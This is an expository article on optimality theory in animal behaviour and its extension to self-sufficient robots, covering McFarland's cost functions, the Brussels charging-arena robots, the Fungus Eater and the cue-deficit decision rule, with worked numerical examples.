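Fitness also replaces the coefficients. In the bird's case, the relative weights of hunger and danger follow from the calculation, because starvation and hawks both reduce the expected number of offspring. But the calculation needs figures for food, predators and future breeding, and if these are wrong, the optimum will be wrong too.

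*Fatness and fitness*, a 2016 paper on evolutionary explanations of obesity, applies this kind of model to an animal that can either rest safely or forage at some risk. If switching between the two brings no extra danger, the best strategy is to forage when reserves are below a single threshold and rest when they are above it. Such an animal appears to have a set point for body fat, and it switches back and forth between foraging and resting around that point. Survival drops much faster when the threshold is too low than when it is too high, because the risk of starvation rises very steeply as reserves shrink, while the risk of predation rises only gradually as the animal spends more time foraging. A squared cost centred on the set point would penalise both errors equally. It can still be a fair approximation for small departures, because almost any smooth curve is close to a parabola near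 its minimum.

Birds presumably don't choose what to do by calculating backwards from nightfall. *Trust your gut* (2018) compares optimal learning about food supplies with a simpler rule that uses the state of the body as evidence. Optimal learning would require Bayesian calculations that most animals are unlikely to manage. The simpler rule does almost as well, because an animal with large reserves has probably been living where food is plentiful.

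Theorists are still extending the calculations. In *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints*, Guo and Hermundstad (2026) consider an animal that has found one patch of food and doesn't know whether there are others. Searching uses energy, so the animal has to work out when to leave the patch and when to give up and return. Experimenters could compare real searches with the optimum in the paper.

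### Would any behaviour fit?

A theorist can make any behaviour optimal by giving a cost of 0 to whatever the animal did in each state and a cost of 1 to everything else. The animal has then minimised its cost, even if all it did was walk in circles. Such a function fails only when behaviour is inconsistent, as when an animal drinks on one occasion and eats on another in exactly the same state. Even then, the theorist can say that the states weren't really the same.

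Pierce and Ollason (1987) argued in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time* that once a behaviour is known, someone can always find a function that makes it optimal, along with many others that don't. If the animal seems to do badly, the researcher may have misjudged what the behaviour was for, and even apparent success may be a coincidence, because the behaviour may serve some other purpose.

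The biologist John Maynard Smith had already conceded part of this in 1978, when he held that researchers assume optimality and test particular ideas about what the animal is optimising. Pierce and Ollason replied that in that case no result could be evidence that animals forage optimally. They are right, and the same is true of McFarland's inverse method, which can't show that a zebra behaves optimally because it begins by assuming so.

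A particular cost function can still fail if the theorist estimates it in one setting and uses it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose that a stickleback with a hunger of 6 attacks at a density of 3. Under the squared cost, this makes c equal to 4. Another theorist might think that the danger of hunger rises as its fourth power, so that the cost is x⁴ + c·u². The two parts of the cost are again equal at the best density, which makes c equal to 144. Both functions fit the observation, and watching more fish with a hunger of 6 would not separate them. But for a fish with a hunger of 4, the first predicts a density of 2 and the second a density of about 1.3, so at least one of them must be wrong.

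A theorist whose prediction failed could say that c had changed in the meantime, perhaps because the second fish was more nervous. That would be reasonable once. But if every new observation needs its own value of c, the theorist is again only recording what the fish did.

Pierce and Ollason raised further problems that this reply doesn't fully meet. The theorist decides which features of the environment matter to the animal and which options it has, and can usually check these assumptions only by watching the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain. Many published tests also looked only for agreement between model and data, which is easier to find when data are scarce. When a model failed, its supporters often amended an assumption and tried again. Testing several rival functions on the same large set of choices would deal with the second problem and make the third harder to hide.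 The first is more difficult to solve. A laboratory helps because the experimenter decides what the options are, but the goal function and the cost function may no longer match in that environment.

They also pointed out that animals often feed below the maximum rate because they are watching for predators, which undermines any theory that treats foraging as a separate activity with its own reward to maximise. This is less of a problem for McFarland than for the theories they were mainly criticising, because the purpose of the cost function in the stickleback model was to combine feeding and vigilance.

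Four years later, *The quest for optimality* (Schoemaker, 1991) brought the question to a wider audience in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles with replies from many other researchers. It compared optimality in biology with utility in economics and principles of least effort in physics. One example was Fermat's principle, that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. The principle predicts how a ray bends when it enters water, although the ray has no goal and does not compare paths. Physicists can also derive the bend causally, from how light behaves at the surface.

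Schoemaker thought the great flexibility of such principles made it easy to look selectively for confirming evidence, rationalise results after the fact, and mistake a prediction for an explanation. That last mistake is possible even with a cost function that passes every test, because the mechanism inside the fish would still be unknown. The journal's invited commentators included Toda, who invented the Fungus Eater, and Cabanac, who by then had his own candidate for what animals maximise.

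### A game of starvation

Korn and Bach's experiment came closer than most to what the critics had asked for, since it compared several functions on the same choices. The subjects were 22 people, mostly students in their twenties, who had to imagine they were hunter-gatherers.

Each round began with an energy bar showing 1 or 2 points. The player chose between two places to forage and stayed there for up to three days. Each day used up a point and brought some chance of finding food. A player whose energy reached zero starved, and that round was worth nothing.

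In one option, the player started with 2 points and had a 40 per cent chance each day of finding 3. Failing on the first two days meant starvation, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Otherwise, the player ended the three days with 2, 5 or 8 points. To estimate the risk of starving, players had to combine the energy in the bar, the odds and the number of days. They never saw how any round turned out.

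The same people also played a casino version, before anyone had mentioned foraging to them. Wheels of fortune offered the same final amounts with the same probabilities, with winning nothing in place of starving. Each person made 960 choices in all. At the end, Korn and Bach picked a few rounds at random and paid out the winnings.

Starvation brought no penalty beyond the lost winnings, so someone who cared only about average winnings had no reason to give it extra weight. Korn and Bach fitted nine models to the choices. Some used the average winnings, alone or with measures of how spread out and lopsided the winnings were. Others came from economics and allowed for people distorting probabilities. The rest added the probability of starvation as a separate factor.

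The best model combined average winnings with the probability of starvation. Korn and Bach estimated a 0.94 probability that the starvation family of models was the most common in the population. People avoided starvation in both versions, but more strongly in the foraging game than in the casino. They also decided faster when the two options differed more in starvation risk or in average winnings.

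This is often what one would expect of a goal function outside the environment that shaped it. Running out of food is catastrophic for a forager, but it only reduced participants' winnings by a few francs in the Zurich laboratory. Korn and Bach similarly suggest that evolution or experience has tuned people's expectations to a world where reaching zero is worse than the pie charts in the task indicated. Still, people took account of average winnings as well as the chance of starving, and for half of the 22 participants the best-fitting model came from one of the families without a separate term for starvation.

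Korn and Bach also admit that an economist could describe the same choices with a utility function that drops sharply at zero, and we can't tell from the choices alone which model is right. Korn and Bach prefer their own because it needs no specially shaped curve and gives a biological reason for the aversion.

Players in Korn and Bach's game had only one store to look after. Korn and Bach suggest that someone with several stores would try to keep down the joint probability of running out of any of them, and would give up a large amount of one to avoid having none of another. McFarland's state space, which has a lethal boundary on each axis, implies the same behaviour, but the game did not test this.

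## McFarland and Bösser apply the theory to robots, 1991 to 1993

An animal's cost function comes from the conditions in which its ancestors lived and died. A robot has no such history, so anyone who builds one on McFarland's principles has to specify where its costs come from. McFarland proposed that they come from the market in which the robot has to sell. He made this proposal in *What It Means for Robot Behaviour to be Adaptive*, a paper for a 1990 conference in Paris that brought together students of animal behaviour and builders of robots. The paper appeared in the proceedings, Meyer and Wilson's *From Animals to Animats*.

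### Natural selection and the market

McFarland held that the comparison between an animal and a product is mathematically exact. A successful animal's genes become more common as rival genes become rarer, and a successful product returns more money than was invested in it. For either design, one needs to know how long it takes to bring any return, how likely it is to fail, and how large the return is if it succeeds. The development period runs from birth to reproduction for an animal, and from the first investment to the first income for a product.

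In the simplest case, where the whole return arrives at once, the calculation is

growth rate = ln(p × R) / T

where p is the chance of success, R is the return on each unit invested and T is the development period. Suppose one cleaning robot takes a year to develop, has an even chance of failing and pays back four times the investment if it succeeds. An investor with money in many such projects doubles it every year. A more careful design takes three years, succeeds nine times in ten and pays back six times the investment. Here the money grows by only about 75 per cent a year, so the hasty design is the better one by this measure. An animal that breeds at a year old and has four young, half of which die before breeding, multiplies at the same rate as the hasty design (ignoring the need for a second parent).

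It matters that the investor has many projects, because good luck in some makes up for bad luck in others, as it does for a gene with copies in thousands of bodies. A small company may have only one product, and the hasty design would bankrupt it half the time.

Genes benefit from the body they help to build, whereas a robot benefits its owner, and its maker gains only if somebody buys it. The cost of a deficit for a zebra is a loss of survival or reproduction, while the costs for a household robot are the nuisance of a dirty floor, the price of electricity and the risk of a flat battery, each weighted by how much a buyer would pay to avoid it.

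McFarland would therefore first ask what niche the robot will occupy, such as that of a toy, a bricklayer or a bomb-disposal machine. Falling over may help sell a toy. Brooks, in the same volume, likewise wanted robots to do something useful for whoever wanted them to exist, in surroundings not built for them.

McFarland also concluded that, since there are no general-purpose animals, there should be no general-purpose robots. This doesn't follow from the mathematics. It only ranks designs by their returns, so it doesn't rule out a general-purpose design whose returns are excellent, as the general-purpose computer's have been.

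In *The point of view of a zoologist*, McFarland states the underlying idea as a principle of optimal design. A system that can change from one version to the next will tend towards the best configuration for the pressures on those versions, whether they come from predators or customers. He therefore argues that designers of real robots, as opposed to "laboratory toys", should plan the sensors, motors and decision-making around the availability and accessibility of the resources the robot needs to keep going, which are r and k in the decision rule.

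The same standard applies to changes within a lifetime. McFarland's example in the Paris paper is a man breathing thin air for four days. Breathing faster helps at once but uses a lot of energy. Making more haemoglobin and red blood cells takes longer but uses less. On this view, adaptation reduces cost, and a robot that learns a shorter route to its charger has adapted in the same sense.

*Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) still makes this comparison. It likens animals that maximise fitness to people who maximise profit, and treats the situation of working robots as similar.

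### Intelligence as an outcome

In their 1993 book, McFarland and Bösser judge intelligence by what behaviour achieves. Similarly, a buyer whose robot cleans the windows well has little reason to care how it decided to clean them. Their examples include bees, which navigate accurately on cloudy days, and moths, whose hearing is simple but effective.

In many night-flying moths, each ear has only two cells that respond to a bat's cries. One responds to faint cries and the other only to loud ones, so the moth can tell a distant bat from a close one. Sandholt (2004), in *A Study of the Generation and Organization of Behaviors for Autonomous Robots*, describes how a hawkmoth escapes by flying away from a distant bat. If the bat is close, the moth flies in loops, makes startling noises or folds its wings and drops, and it starts flying again once the bat has gone.

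Jingling keys can also make a moth drop, because they give off ultrasound. The moth responds without reasoning, and its response works well where ultrasound nearly always comes from a bat. This is why McFarland and Bösser attribute intelligence to behaviour in a particular environment.

McFarland and Bösser's view differed from that of many artificial intelligence researchers of the time, who looked for intelligence in the manipulation of symbols. Pfeifer classed the book as an attempt to understand intelligent behaviour through the principles of micro-economics, the study of how individuals and firms allocate scarce resources.

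Outcomes are good evidence only if there are enough of them. A robot might clean one kitchen perfectly because its designer had measured that kitchen, and fail in the flat next door. Testing it in more kitchens would expose this without anyone examining how the robot works. But a designer has to build a mechanism that produces the outcomes. Wawerla complains that behavioural ecology mostly describes what animals do or ought to do, while a robot needs a method that generates behaviour from what its sensors detect, within its limits of speed and storage.

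McFarland later distinguished some of the mechanisms that can produce the same result. According to *Guilty Robots* (2009), a review of his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, a goal-achieving system changes its behaviour when it reaches the goal, for instance by stopping. A goal-seeking system works towards a goal without representing it internally. In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. A dishwashing robot could get plates equally clean by scrubbing until a sensor detects no more grease or by comparing each plate with a stored image of a clean one.

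### Automata and autonomous agents

Mechanism matters more in McFarland's account of autonomy, which he developed in *Defining motivation and cognition in animals* (1991) and *Animals as cost-based robots* (1992). In an automaton, whether animal or machine, motivation is the part of the total state that determines behaviour. The zebra with a balance beam inside it would be an automaton, because the beam determines its behaviour.

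An autonomous agent has some control over itself, and its motivational state includes an evaluation of the likely consequences of what it might do next. A robot of this kind would predict what would happen if it washed the dishes now or recharged instead, and compare the two outcomes. McFarland argues that such an evaluation implies optimisation by some motivational criterion, because the agent needs a standard for ranking the predicted outcomes.

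"Optimisation" may be too strong a word. An agent could consider its options one at a time and take the first whose consequences were good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon thought people often do. It would still need a standard for judging what was good enough.

Predicting consequences also leads to the frame problem, which *Animals as cost-based robots* takes from the artificial intelligence literature. A reasoning system has to work out which facts an action changes and which it leaves alone, and the list has no obvious end. For example, washing a plate wets the plate and warms the sink but doesn't move the table. McFarland sorted the consequences of a robot's behaviour into those that alter the robot's own state, those that alter its environment and those that are irrelevant. A cost function gives a test of irrelevance, since the robot can ignore anything that makes no difference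 to its present or future costs. But the robot may have to deduce a consequence before it can tell whether it affects those costs.

McFarland expected designers of autonomous robots to compromise by having the robots follow fixed rules in some situations and plan in others. For example, a robot with a nearly flat battery hardly needs to plan ahead in detail.

In everyday use, autonomy means freedom from outside control. McFarland asks what an outsider would have to know to exercise that control. A keeper who wants to use a bucket of water to lure a zebra across a field has to know that the zebra is thirsty. If the zebra also weighs consequences, the keeper needs to know what it expects to happen at the bucket and how much that matters to it. Both depend on the zebra's history. An outsider who lacks this knowledge can't reliably override the animal's control of itself.

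Self-control requires motivation because it has to be directed at something. A robot that carried out every instruction would have only its owner's goals, whereas McFarland's autonomous robot derives its goals from its own state. If its owner told it to clean the windows when it had hardly any charge left, it would go and recharge.

Under this definition, a robot's autonomy depends partly on what outsiders know about it. If engineers fit the robot with a radio link that reports its charge, its predictions and the values it gives them, it becomes less autonomous, even though it still makes decisions in the same way. Makers can usually read a robot's memory, so their robots would be autonomous in relation to the owner but perhaps not in relation to the maker. Outsiders' ignorance isn't enough to make something autonomous, because it must also control itself. A supermarket trolley with a bad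 wheel doesn't meet that condition, even though nobody can steer it.

McFarland distinguishes autonomy from self-sufficiency. A robot that follows fixed rules and never runs out of charge is self-sufficient but still an automaton. A robot that evaluates its options well but needs someone to change its batteries is autonomous to some degree but not self-sufficient. Neither property requires the robot to feel anything, though in 2008 McFarland asked whether pleasure might be the criterion in some agents.

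### The house-cleaning robot

By the tenth chapter of their book, "The Goal Function in Robot Architecture", McFarland and Bösser have specified the household robot and its four activities. The designer writes a utility function for each activity, giving its value in different states, and combines these functions into one goal function for the whole robot. Wahde notes in *Utility and rational decision-making* that McFarland and Bösser used quadratic costs, as in the earlier work on animals.

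Suppose the robot's battery holds 6 units of charge and is down by 5. The dishes have a deficit of 6, the floors 8 and the windows 10. The simplest way to combine the costs is a weighted sum:

cost = 2 × battery² + dishes² + floors² + ½ × windows²

The weights reflect the buyer's priorities. At the same deficit, neglected dishes matter twice as much as dirty windows, and charge matters most because everything else depends on it.

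The robot compares its activities by the d·r·k rule, multiplying each product by its weight. It then subtracts from each chore's product a correction for the charge the chore drains from the battery, just as the zebra had to allow for the thirst that dry grass caused. Cleaning floors uses 1 unit of charge an hour, so when the battery is down by 5, the correction is 1 × 2 × 5 = 10.

| Activity | Reduction per hour | Charge used per hour | Net product, battery down by 5 | Net product, battery down by 1 |
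|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recharging | 4 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Dishes | 3 | 0.5 | 13 | 17 |
| Floors | 2 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Windows | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

The windows have the largest deficit, but with so little charge left, cleaning them would do exactly as much harm as good, so the robot recharges. If the chores have not grown in the meantime, it should be washing dishes an hour later. The robot has no fixed charge level at which it stops work, because the right time to stop depends on how much work is waiting and how quickly the robot can do it.

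Like the zebra's cost function, this sum assumes that the needs are separable, but household chores often aren't. The robot can't put dishes away before it has washed them, and washing them may splash the floor. An owner expecting guests may care less about a clean floor if the sink is full. The designer would need an extra term for each pair of deficits that interact, which means up to six more terms for four deficits and up to 45 for ten.

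McFarland and Bösser also explain how to tell whether a goal function will lead to stable behaviour. The robot must at least have enough time for its chores and recharging. If dishes accumulate at 0.5 units an hour, floor dirt at 0.4 and window dirt at 0.1, the robot must spend a sixth of its time on dishes, a fifth on floors and a tenth on windows to keep up. This work uses an average of a third of a unit of charge an hour, and replacing that charge takes another twelfth of the robot's time, bringing the total to 55 per cent. If lodgers moved in and doubled every chore, the total would be 110 per cent, and the dirt would accumulate under any goal function.

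When there is enough time, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's method can show that the house will return to order after a disturbance. The method requires a quantity that is zero when everything is in order, positive otherwise, and always falling while the robot works. The cost can serve as this quantity. New dirt constantly raises the cost, and a robot that gave each activity its share of the 55 per cent would exactly cancel the rise. A robot that spends all its time on whichever activity has the largest product reduces the cost at least as fast per working hour, and it works more hours, so the cost must fall. With the battery down by 1, for example, new dirt adds 6.7 on the scale of the products and dishwashing removes 17.

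The robot can run out of power even while its total cost is falling. After a large party, the dishes have a deficit of 60 and the battery has a deficit of 1. Dishwashing has a product of 179 and recharging a product of 8, so the robot washes. The total cost falls steadily for ten hours, but then the battery is empty, with 35 units of dishes still in the sink. As with the zebra, the squared cost does not keep the robot away from the lethal boundary, so the robot also needs something like a rule that sends it to the charger while it can still get there.

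### St Johnston's criticisms

St Johnston, a researcher in the Robotics Laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, objected in the Times Higher Education review that these calculations assume the robot knows how many dirty dishes there are. In 1995 computer vision could not reliably pick out plates in a real kitchen, let alone tell dirty ones from clean. Even recharging required the robot to find its way back to the charger, which was extremely difficult. Nobody could yet build a robot that reliably did any of the four activities. St Johnston would have been more convinced if the robot could also evaluate the cost of getting lost or of trying to wash paper plates.

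McFarland and Bösser could have added those two costs without changing the theory. Breaking the chores into pieces a robot could manage is harder. Other engineers designing a vacuum-cleaning robot in 1993 found that office chairs with legs radiating from a central post confused its proximity sensors. They avoided the problem by assuming the robot would not have to clean around such legs.

If designers broke the chores into simple skills, each would be easier to build, but the robot would have many more activities to choose from. The goal function was already complicated and slow to compute with four. McFarland and Bösser acknowledged that the number of candidates at any moment must be small. They proposed a review procedure to shorten the list, but St Johnston points out that they never explained how it could work.

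St Johnston also objected that the book did not support its theory with behaviour from a real robot. Its only example of such behaviour came on the last page and illustrated emergent functionality, in which simple parts together do something that none does alone. A robot might follow a wall, for instance, because one reflex turns it towards nearby surfaces and another turns it away when it gets too close. St Johnston doubted that a robot could assess the consequences of such behaviour, since the designer has not programmed wall-following as a separate activity. The robot could perhaps measure the effect by comparing its state before and after following a stretch of wall, but it would then have to learn values that McFarland and Bösser expected the designer to supply.

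St Johnston wrote in the review that the market analogy "takes us nowhere" and that the animal examples were there mainly for atmosphere. That is too harsh on the analogy. It doesn't help a designer build a plate detector, but it does show whose preferences should determine the weights. St Johnston was kinder about the book's distinctions, including its account of autonomy.

Robots built in Brussels from 1992 onward showed some of the missing behaviour, doing work simple enough for their sensors. Household products each handled one of the coarse tasks. By 2004, Sandholt could list robotic lawn mowers and vacuum cleaners from several manufacturers. These products fit McFarland's prediction of specialised robots rather well, but a robot that only vacuums never has to choose between cleaning floors and washing dishes.

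Wahde and co-workers partly solved the problem of the unwieldy goal function. Wahde agrees in *Utility and rational decision-making* that setting utilities by hand becomes unmanageable with more than a few behaviours, because the designer has to work out how useful each one is in every relevant situation. The group instead used evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate utility functions, keep those that work best and vary them over repeated rounds. Sandholt used the method to organise four behaviours in a robot, the same number as in the house-cleaning design, and found the results promising. Sandholt's robot had few enough behaviours to compare them all, so it didn't need the shortlist that McFarland and Bösser left unexplained.

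## Robots that divide their time between work and refuelling, 1992 to 1998

Masanao Toda invented the Fungus Eater, an imaginary robot on a distant planet, in 1961 because he wanted to change how psychologists work. They mostly studied one faculty at a time, for example by having people memorise lists of nonsense syllables. Toda argued that they would learn more from a complete creature, even a simple one, that has to see, move, handle objects and decide what to do. In *Embodied Cognitive Science*, Pfeifer and Scheier explain that the planet's distance matters because a robot too far away for remote control has to rely on its own sensors and look after its own energy. Everything the Fungus Eater does uses energy, including thinking.

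Toda also sketched a control program. According to Wawerla, he gave ore a value in proportion to its amount, and gave each unit of fungus only an "induced" value, equal to the extra ore that the robot could collect by eating it. This puts both resources on one scale, but the exchange rate depends on how much fungus the robot already has. To find the rate, the robot would need to know how much ore it could expect to collect from each level of its fungus store. Wawerla points out that this is hard to work out in a changing environment and that Toda gave no method. A robot that tried to learn it from experience would have to let its fungus nearly run out, and one mistake would then kill it.

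In 1964 Nakahara and Toda turned the problem into a game that they could solve numerically. In each round the player uses a unit of fungus and chooses whether to concentrate on fungus or uranium, and then chance determines what turns up. The choice matters only if both turn up, because a player that finds just one gets it anyway. Wawerla objects that this removes most of the difficulty. In one example, the player has 9 units of fungus to last 31 rounds and gains 3 more with each find, so it needs a little over seven finds to survive. A player that always concentrated on uranium would still get fungus about six times, so on average it would nearly reach the end without missing any uranium.

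Rolf Pfeifer later simulated a Fungus Eater with a very simple policy. The robot compared its energy level with the rate at which it was collecting ore, and attended to whichever was lower. Pfeifer was interested in the emotions that people attributed to the robot when they watched it, and did not analyse how good the policy was.

Pfeifer and Scheier illustrate irrecoverable deficits with a can-collecting robot that, like a Fungus Eater, can fail at either of its tasks. Suppose cans arrive at 20 an hour and the robot collects 30 an hour while it works. If it spends a quarter of its time charging, it reduces the backlog by 2.5 cans an hour, or 60 a day. If it spends half its time charging, the backlog grows by 5 cans an hour, with no identifiable moment of failure. An energy deficit, however, becomes irrecoverable at a definite moment, when the robot has less charge than it needs to reach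 the charger, though it may go on working normally for some time afterwards.

Cans also accumulate faster by day than by night, so Pfeifer and Scheier judge self-sufficiency over a full daily cycle. A robot that ends each day further behind than it began will probably never catch up.

### The Brussels arena

McFarland and the computer scientist Luc Steels began building self-sufficient robots at the Free University of Brussels around 1990. They started by reconstructing the "tortoises" of the cybernetics pioneer Grey Walter, which were small wheeled machines that steered by light. The Brussels robots were made largely of Lego. They wandered around an arena, moved towards the light on a charging station, and drew current when their charging rods touched the station.

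Once a robot could recharge itself, it had no need to do anything else. Steels recalls in *Intelligence with Representation* (2003) that a robot that stayed in the charging station would have kept running for ever. He and McFarland therefore added competitors, which were boxes containing lamps that drew current from the same supply as the charging station. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again.

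Suppose the supply delivers 10 units of energy an hour and the lamps use 9 at full brightness, leaving 1 for the charging station. A robot that uses 2 units an hour while standing still will lose 1 unit an hour even on the charger, and a full 10-unit battery will be empty in ten hours. But if the robot spends half its time knocking boxes and this keeps the lamps down to an average of 3 units an hour, 7 will reach the station. The robot uses 3 units an hour while driving and 2 while charging, an average of 2.5, which leaves 4.5 units an hour, enough to power a second robot that does no work.

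McFarland and Bösser's household robot had to work because its buyer wanted clean dishes, and the designer had to write that preference into the goal function. In the Brussels arena, a robot that neglected its work ran short of energy whatever anyone wanted, much as an animal on the savannah suffers if it doesn't drink. Constructor University's project page, *Robot Ecosystem*, describes the boxes as a working task "paid in energy". In *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, Steels (1994) compares charging to feeding and dimming the lamps to getting rid of parasites.

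Steels and McFarland also wanted the robots to depend on each other. One robot could dim the lamps while the other charged, but the one on the charger might then stay there and let its partner run down. They planned to make the arena too demanding for a single robot, so that each would benefit from letting the other charge. A robot would be able to request the charger by making a sound, or switch off the station's light to keep other robots away. Steels reported in 1994 that the basic system worked, though it worked with one robot as well as with two. People who didn't know the design thought the robots were cooperating, although nobody had programmed them to.

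The robots had no central mechanism for choosing an activity. Six simple behaviours ran all the time, and each contributed to the speed of the left and right motors. One kept the robot moving forward, one made it back away from anything it touched, and others turned it towards the blue light of the charging station or the yellow light of the boxes. These behaviours combined to produce the knocking. The yellow light attracted the robot until it hit the box, the collision made it back off, and the light attracted it again. This continued until the lamp was dim, so the robot knocked more times when the lamp was brighter, without counting.

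The robot left the charger by a similar mechanism. One behaviour cancelled its forward movement while current flowed into the battery. The current fell as the battery filled, and the robot drove off. The current also fell if the lamps had drained the supply, so the robot drove off then too.

Two internal variables, which Steels calls motivations, influenced where the robot went next. The first, energy debt, increased as the battery ran down and strengthened the robot's turn towards blue light. The second increased when the robot still needed charge but the station had little available, and it strengthened the turn towards yellow light.

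A strong light and a large energy debt both made a robot turn harder towards the charger, which resembles McFarland's multiplication of opportunity by need. But Steels added the competing influences, whereas McFarland's rule compares them and selects one activity. Adding helps when two opportunities lie in nearly the same direction, since a Brussels robot on its way to the charger might still push against a box that it passed. When the lights are on opposite sides, though, the two turns partly cancel, and the robot may head for neither.

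### The basic cycle

In 1997, McFarland and Spier described the life of a self-sufficient robot as a repeated path through its state space. According to Wawerla, the simplest such space has one axis for energy and one for money. In the basic cycle, the robot works, finds fuel and refuels.

Suppose a robot starts with a full battery of 8 units. It works for five hours, using 5 units and earning 12 coins. It then spends an hour looking for a charger, which uses another unit, and two hours replacing the 6 units it has used. On a graph with energy on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical, work moves the robot's state left and up, and the search moves it straight left. Refuelling moves it straight right if fuel is free, or right and down if the robot has to pay.

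| Price of a unit of fuel | Money gained over one cycle | Path |
|---|---:|---|
| Free | 12 | Open; the next cycle starts much higher |
| 1 coin | 6 | Open; the next cycle starts higher |
| 2 coins | 0 | Closed, roughly a triangle |
| 2.5 coins | −3 | Open; the next cycle starts lower |

A profit therefore appears as a cycle that doesn't close. A robot can also lose money steadily, for instance by paying rent. With free fuel and a rent of 1.5 coins an hour, the eight-hour cycle would close again but with a different shape, because the search and refuelling segments would both slope downwards.

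A cycle that drifts towards the lethal boundary can't continue for ever. If energy costs 2.5 coins a unit, a robot with savings of 9 coins could pay for three full charges but not a fourth. Working longer between charges would not help, because each unit of energy it spends on work earns only 2.4 coins. If energy costs 2 coins a unit, a larger battery would help. A robot that could spend 10 units on work before each search would earn 24 coins and pay 22 for fuel.

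The drift can also be along the energy axis. Suppose the robot always leaves the charger after two hours, but competing lamps have cut its energy intake from 6 units to 5. Each cycle would look almost like the one before, but the robot would start its second cycle with 7 units and its third with 6, and its battery would be empty just as it reached the charger for the third time.

Wawerla objects that McFarland and Spier's basic cycle includes the journey from work to fuel but leaves out the journey back, when a robot can usually neither earn nor charge. If the return trip takes one unit in the example, the robot's break-even price drops from 2 coins to about 1.7. He also objects, as he does to behavioural ecology in general, that the diagram shows whether a routine is sustainable but not how a robot halfway through its work should decide whether to stop.

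### The cue-deficit rule

McFarland and Spier's robots chose between working and refuelling with the cue-deficit rule, which is the d·r·k rule with availability and accessibility combined into a single cue. The robot calculates the strength of each cue from its current sensor readings, then multiplies each cue by the corresponding deficit. If the product for work is greater than the product for energy, the robot works. Otherwise it goes to refuel.

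Suppose cues range from 0 to 1 and the battery holds 10 units. The robot sees a box with a cue of 0.6 and has a work deficit of 2, so the product of cue and deficit for work is 1.2. It also sees the charger some way off, with a cue of 0.3. When the battery is down by 3 units, the product for energy is 0.9 and the robot works. If the product for work stays the same, the robot will go to the charger when the battery is down by more than 4 units.

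If the robot happened to pass close to the charger, where the cue was 0.8, it would stop to refuel with the battery down by only 1.5 units. A robot with a fixed threshold can't take advantage of being near the charger.

The rule also gives the robot some persistence. As it approaches the charger, the energy cue gets stronger and the cue from the box behind it gets weaker. At the charger, the energy cue might be 1 and the box cue 0.3, with a work deficit that has risen to 3. The robot, which set off for the charger at an energy deficit of 4, will then stay until that deficit falls to 0.9, even though no margin was built in to prevent dithering. The gap between the two deficits depends on how quickly the cues fade with distance, so it need not match the actual cost of switching.

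But the rule fails when the robot can't see a charger. The energy cue is then zero, so multiplying it by any deficit gives zero, and the robot keeps working until its battery is empty.

The derivation of the product assumed an agent that could serve either need immediately. A robot that can't see a charger can't reduce its energy deficit in the next minute, so the product is correct for immediate charging. But it omits the value of searching for a charger, which makes charging possible later.

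Spier's solution was an ambient cue, a small constant that keeps every cue above zero. Wawerla describes it as the robot's trust that the resource exists somewhere. The battery holds 10 units. With an ambient cue of 0.2 and a work product of 1.2, the robot starts searching when it has used 6 units, which leaves 4 for the search. With an ambient cue of 0.1, it would not start until it had used 12 units, which is more than the battery holds.

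The designer is therefore still choosing something like a threshold, although it moves with the amount of work waiting and the strength of the work cue. Where chargers are rare, the robot would need a higher ambient cue to survive, so that it left its work sooner and had more charge for what would probably be a longer search. A designer who thought of the ambient cue as trust that a charger is near might reasonably lower it instead, and the robot would then leave later, with less charge.

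### Tools and a contest among strategies

Spier and McFarland first tested the d·r·k rule on a simulated agent in 1996. In this test, accessibility depended on whether the agent used a tool, so the agent had to choose a tool as well as a resource. Wawerla reports that this agent did better than one that never used tools and one that always used them.

A small example shows how an agent that always holds a stick and one that never uses it can both do worse than one that switches. Suppose an agent has a food deficit of 5 and a water deficit of 6, and both resources are fully available. With the stick it eats at 4 units an hour instead of 2, but drinks at only 1 unit an hour instead of 3. Eating with the stick has the largest product of deficit and rate, at 20, so the agent should start there. Once the food deficit falls below 4.5, drinking without the stick has the larger product, at 18, and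 the agent should put the stick down. An agent that always held the stick would go on eating for much too long, because its product for drinking would be only 6, while one that never used it would always eat at half speed.

The test shows that choosing tools according to need helps. Both rivals were inflexible, so the result doesn't establish that the product is the best way to choose.

In 1997 Spier and McFarland compared the cue-deficit rule with four other strategies in a more demanding simulation. The agent had to manage two resources. They thought adding a third would teach researchers little more about decisions, but Wawerla doubts this. A robot that needs water as well as fungus, or can earn a reward for gold as well as ore, has many more combinations to consider. Researchers still use two resources, as in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active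 Inference Framework* (2024), where a simulated agent needs food and company.

Spier and McFarland ran all five strategies in many environments. They varied how far the agent could see and how the resources were distributed, including whether they lay in clumps or were scattered. Wawerla summarises the results in words, partly from his own reading of the published graphs:

| Strategy | What the agent does | Result |
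|---|---|---|
| Cue-deficit | Follows the larger product of cue and deficit | Very good in all environments |
| Nearest resource | Consumes whatever is closest | Remarkably good for such a simple rule |
| Largest deficit | Serves the larger deficit, searching if necessary | Generally poor |
| Lowest squared cost | Picks the resource that would leave it with the lowest cost | Generally poor |
| Lowest squared cost with a fallback | Does the same, but takes the nearest resource if its choice is out of view | About as good as cue-deficit |

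The two strategies based on squared cost apply McFarland's cost function directly. For each resource, the agent predicts both deficits as they would be after it had travelled there and consumed it:

cost of choosing A = (deficit in A − payoff + growth on the way)² + (deficit in B + growth on the way + any loss from consuming A)²

Suppose an agent has a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 4, and the cost is the sum of their squares. Each deficit grows by 0.2 with every step. A meal removes 3 units from the food deficit only, and a drink removes 3 from the water deficit only. Food is 10 steps away and water is 2. Going for the food would leave a food deficit of 5 and a water deficit of 6, for a cost of 61. Going for the water would leave a food deficit of 6.4 and a water deficit of 1.4, for a cost of about 43. The agent should therefore drink first, whereas an agent that always served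 its largest deficit would go for the food.

The calculation covers only the next meal. It also requires the distance to each resource, which an agent can't measure directly when the resource is out of sight.

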